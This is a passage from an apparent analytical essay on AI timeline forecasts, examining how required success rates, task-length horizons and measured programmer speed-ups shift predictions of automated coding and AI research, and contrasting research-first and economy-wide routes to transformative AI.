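Cotra's evidence included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A company could have used the model for all 14 if it had a perfect check and was willing to keep retrying, but for only four if it needed the model to work every time. Much of the disagreement about timelines is about whether to count the tasks a model can sometimes solve or only those it solves reliably.

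Cotra also doubts that very long tasks need very long horizons. A month of software work usually divides into pieces that different people can do, so agents that consistently finished 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. They would need to be consistent because failures compound. If a project has 12 pieces and an agent succeeds at each half the time, it completes all 12 without a failure about once in 4,000 tries. If someone can check each piece and have it redone, finishing the project takes an average of 24 attempts at individual pieces. Cotra thinks splitting up projects probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

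### The success rate in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is one of the few groups to include a required success rate in a forecast. In *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI system would match the best engineers at an AI company on any coding task in AI research, while being much faster and cheaper. They set the required success rate on long projects at 80%, though they were "highly uncertain".

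An 80% success rate is low for software that replaces a whole staff, but Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that people fail at difficult projects too. They thought an AI system with the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as the human researchers could match them with a success rate somewhat below 50%. The models of the time had much more uneven skills, which might have required a rate above 90%. Lifland and Jurkovic expected later systems to be better at planning and correcting mistakes, and chose 80% partly because METR already published that figure.

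They did not model uncertainty about the success rate, because a forecaster can get the same effect by changing the required task length. The next table converts both success rate and task length into waiting time. It starts from 80% success on one-month tasks and assumes a constant hazard, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a work year of 2,000 hours.

| Stricter requirement | Extra doublings | Extra delay |
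|---|---|---|
| 99% success on one-month tasks | 4.5 | 16 months |
| 99.9% success on one-month tasks | 7.8 | 28 months |
| 80% success on one-year tasks | 3.6 | 13 months |
| 80% success on 100-year tasks | 10.2 | 37 months |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was unsure whether automating coding would require an 80%-success horizon of one month or 100 years. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so a very long horizon on them might correspond to a much shorter one in practice. This uncertainty shifts the forecast by about as much time as requiring 99.9% reliability does.

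Impressions of new models have also changed the requirement. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That is about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. The cut and faster measured progress helped move his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

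By August, the group was no longer sure that any finite horizon corresponded to automated coding. It instead gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months. He took a 20-fold speed-up as the point where coding is fully automated. To reach it, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028.

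A measured speed-up has an advantage over an arbitrary success rate because it already includes the time people spend checking and fixing bad work. But it reflects today's mix of supervised tasks. If the last tasks to be automated are the ones where mistakes are hardest to catch, the speed-up could grow smoothly and then slow just before people become unnecessary.

### The November move to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar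 work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Their main evidence was METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Applying 80% to the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. In the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%.

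The estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up from AI depends on uncertain inputs. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be. If AI accounts for the same 80% of that acceleration, its speed-up would be between 1.08 and 2.5 times. The lower figure would not justify moving a forecast by years. METR's estimate also covers mostly clearly defined tasks, where unreliability does the least harm.

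The simple extrapolations in the update's summary extend trends in research judgment, in the speed-up that staff report or in the share of work that AI does, and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. None of them requires a particular success rate. Leaving one out makes sense if errors already slow those trends and will keep slowing them by the same proportion. But the dates would be too early if people are currently catching errors that AIs doing research on their own would miss.

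Reliability is seldom the largest uncertainty in these models, and other modeling choices can move a forecast much further than one or two more nines of reliability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from February, points out that the AI Futures model's date for automated coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether each doubling of the horizon is assumed to get easier. METR's own model has eight parameters instead of 33, but its date of about 2032 is older than the evidence behind the November update.

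### Two routes to transformative AI

Whether insufficient reliability delays transformative AI depends mostly on how the transformation happens. AI might first speed up AI research, with people or programs checking its work, and the resulting better systems might then transform everything else. Or the transformation might have to wait until AI can work unattended in ordinary firms, hospitals, courts and factories.

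The best argument for the first route is that most research experiments already fail. A lab that tries 100 ideas needs only a few good ones and a way to recognize them. A training run often provides that test, since researchers can see whether the new model scores better. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, adds that many AI researchers' jobs consist largely of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. OpenAI's staff already rely heavily on agents that finish fewer than half of such tasks unaided. If people still had to do or check a tenth of the work at their old speed, and agents did the rest almost instantly, research labor could become up to ten times faster.

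Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that AI research might begin to speed up substantially once models could complete one-month tasks with 80% success. It estimated that this would take four years if the length of tasks models could complete at that success rate doubled every 170 days. If that length is now four to eight hours and doubles every 3.6 months, models will reach one-month tasks between spring and summer 2028. In this scenario, the acceleration can begin without 99.9% success.

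Fully automating research may require high reliability. A company that fires all its human researchers loses the people who check the work. AI reviewers could replace them, but different models make many of the same errors, and research judgment is hard to check and something current agents are weak at. If AI can't do the last tenth of the work, that tenth could limit the speed-up to tenfold for some time. Unreliability is therefore a much better reason to doubt that research will be fully automated in 2027 than to doubt that it will be much faster by then.

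The case for the second route is that "transformative" implies an industrial revolution, which changes how most people work, and most work lacks the automated tests that software has. A wrong dose, a missed tax filing or a badly wired building may go unnoticed for months. Firms will want several more nines of reliability before they stop checking, and at METR's current pace each nine takes about a year. Karpathy added that society has to settle the law and the insurance, and that people will obstruct AI much as they have disabled Waymos by putting traffic cones on them. Driverless cars took 12 years to get from a perfect drive to a fleet of 4,000, which is a reason to doubt that AI will transform work within months of a good demonstration.

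Supporters of the first route can reply that faster research would shorten the wait for every later nine of reliability. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a nine that now takes a year would take four months. The reply is strong for digital work, where thousands of copies of a model can run thousands of trials in a day. It is probably the best reason not to simply add Karpathy's decade to a forecast.

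Faster AI research helps less where the evidence has to come from the physical world. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beats that rate, which would take five quarters at Waymo's present pace. Better AI could improve the cars and the simulations, but driving the miles would still take more cars or more time. Medicine and construction have similar waits, so even a very fast acceleration in AI research could leave parts of the economy years behind.
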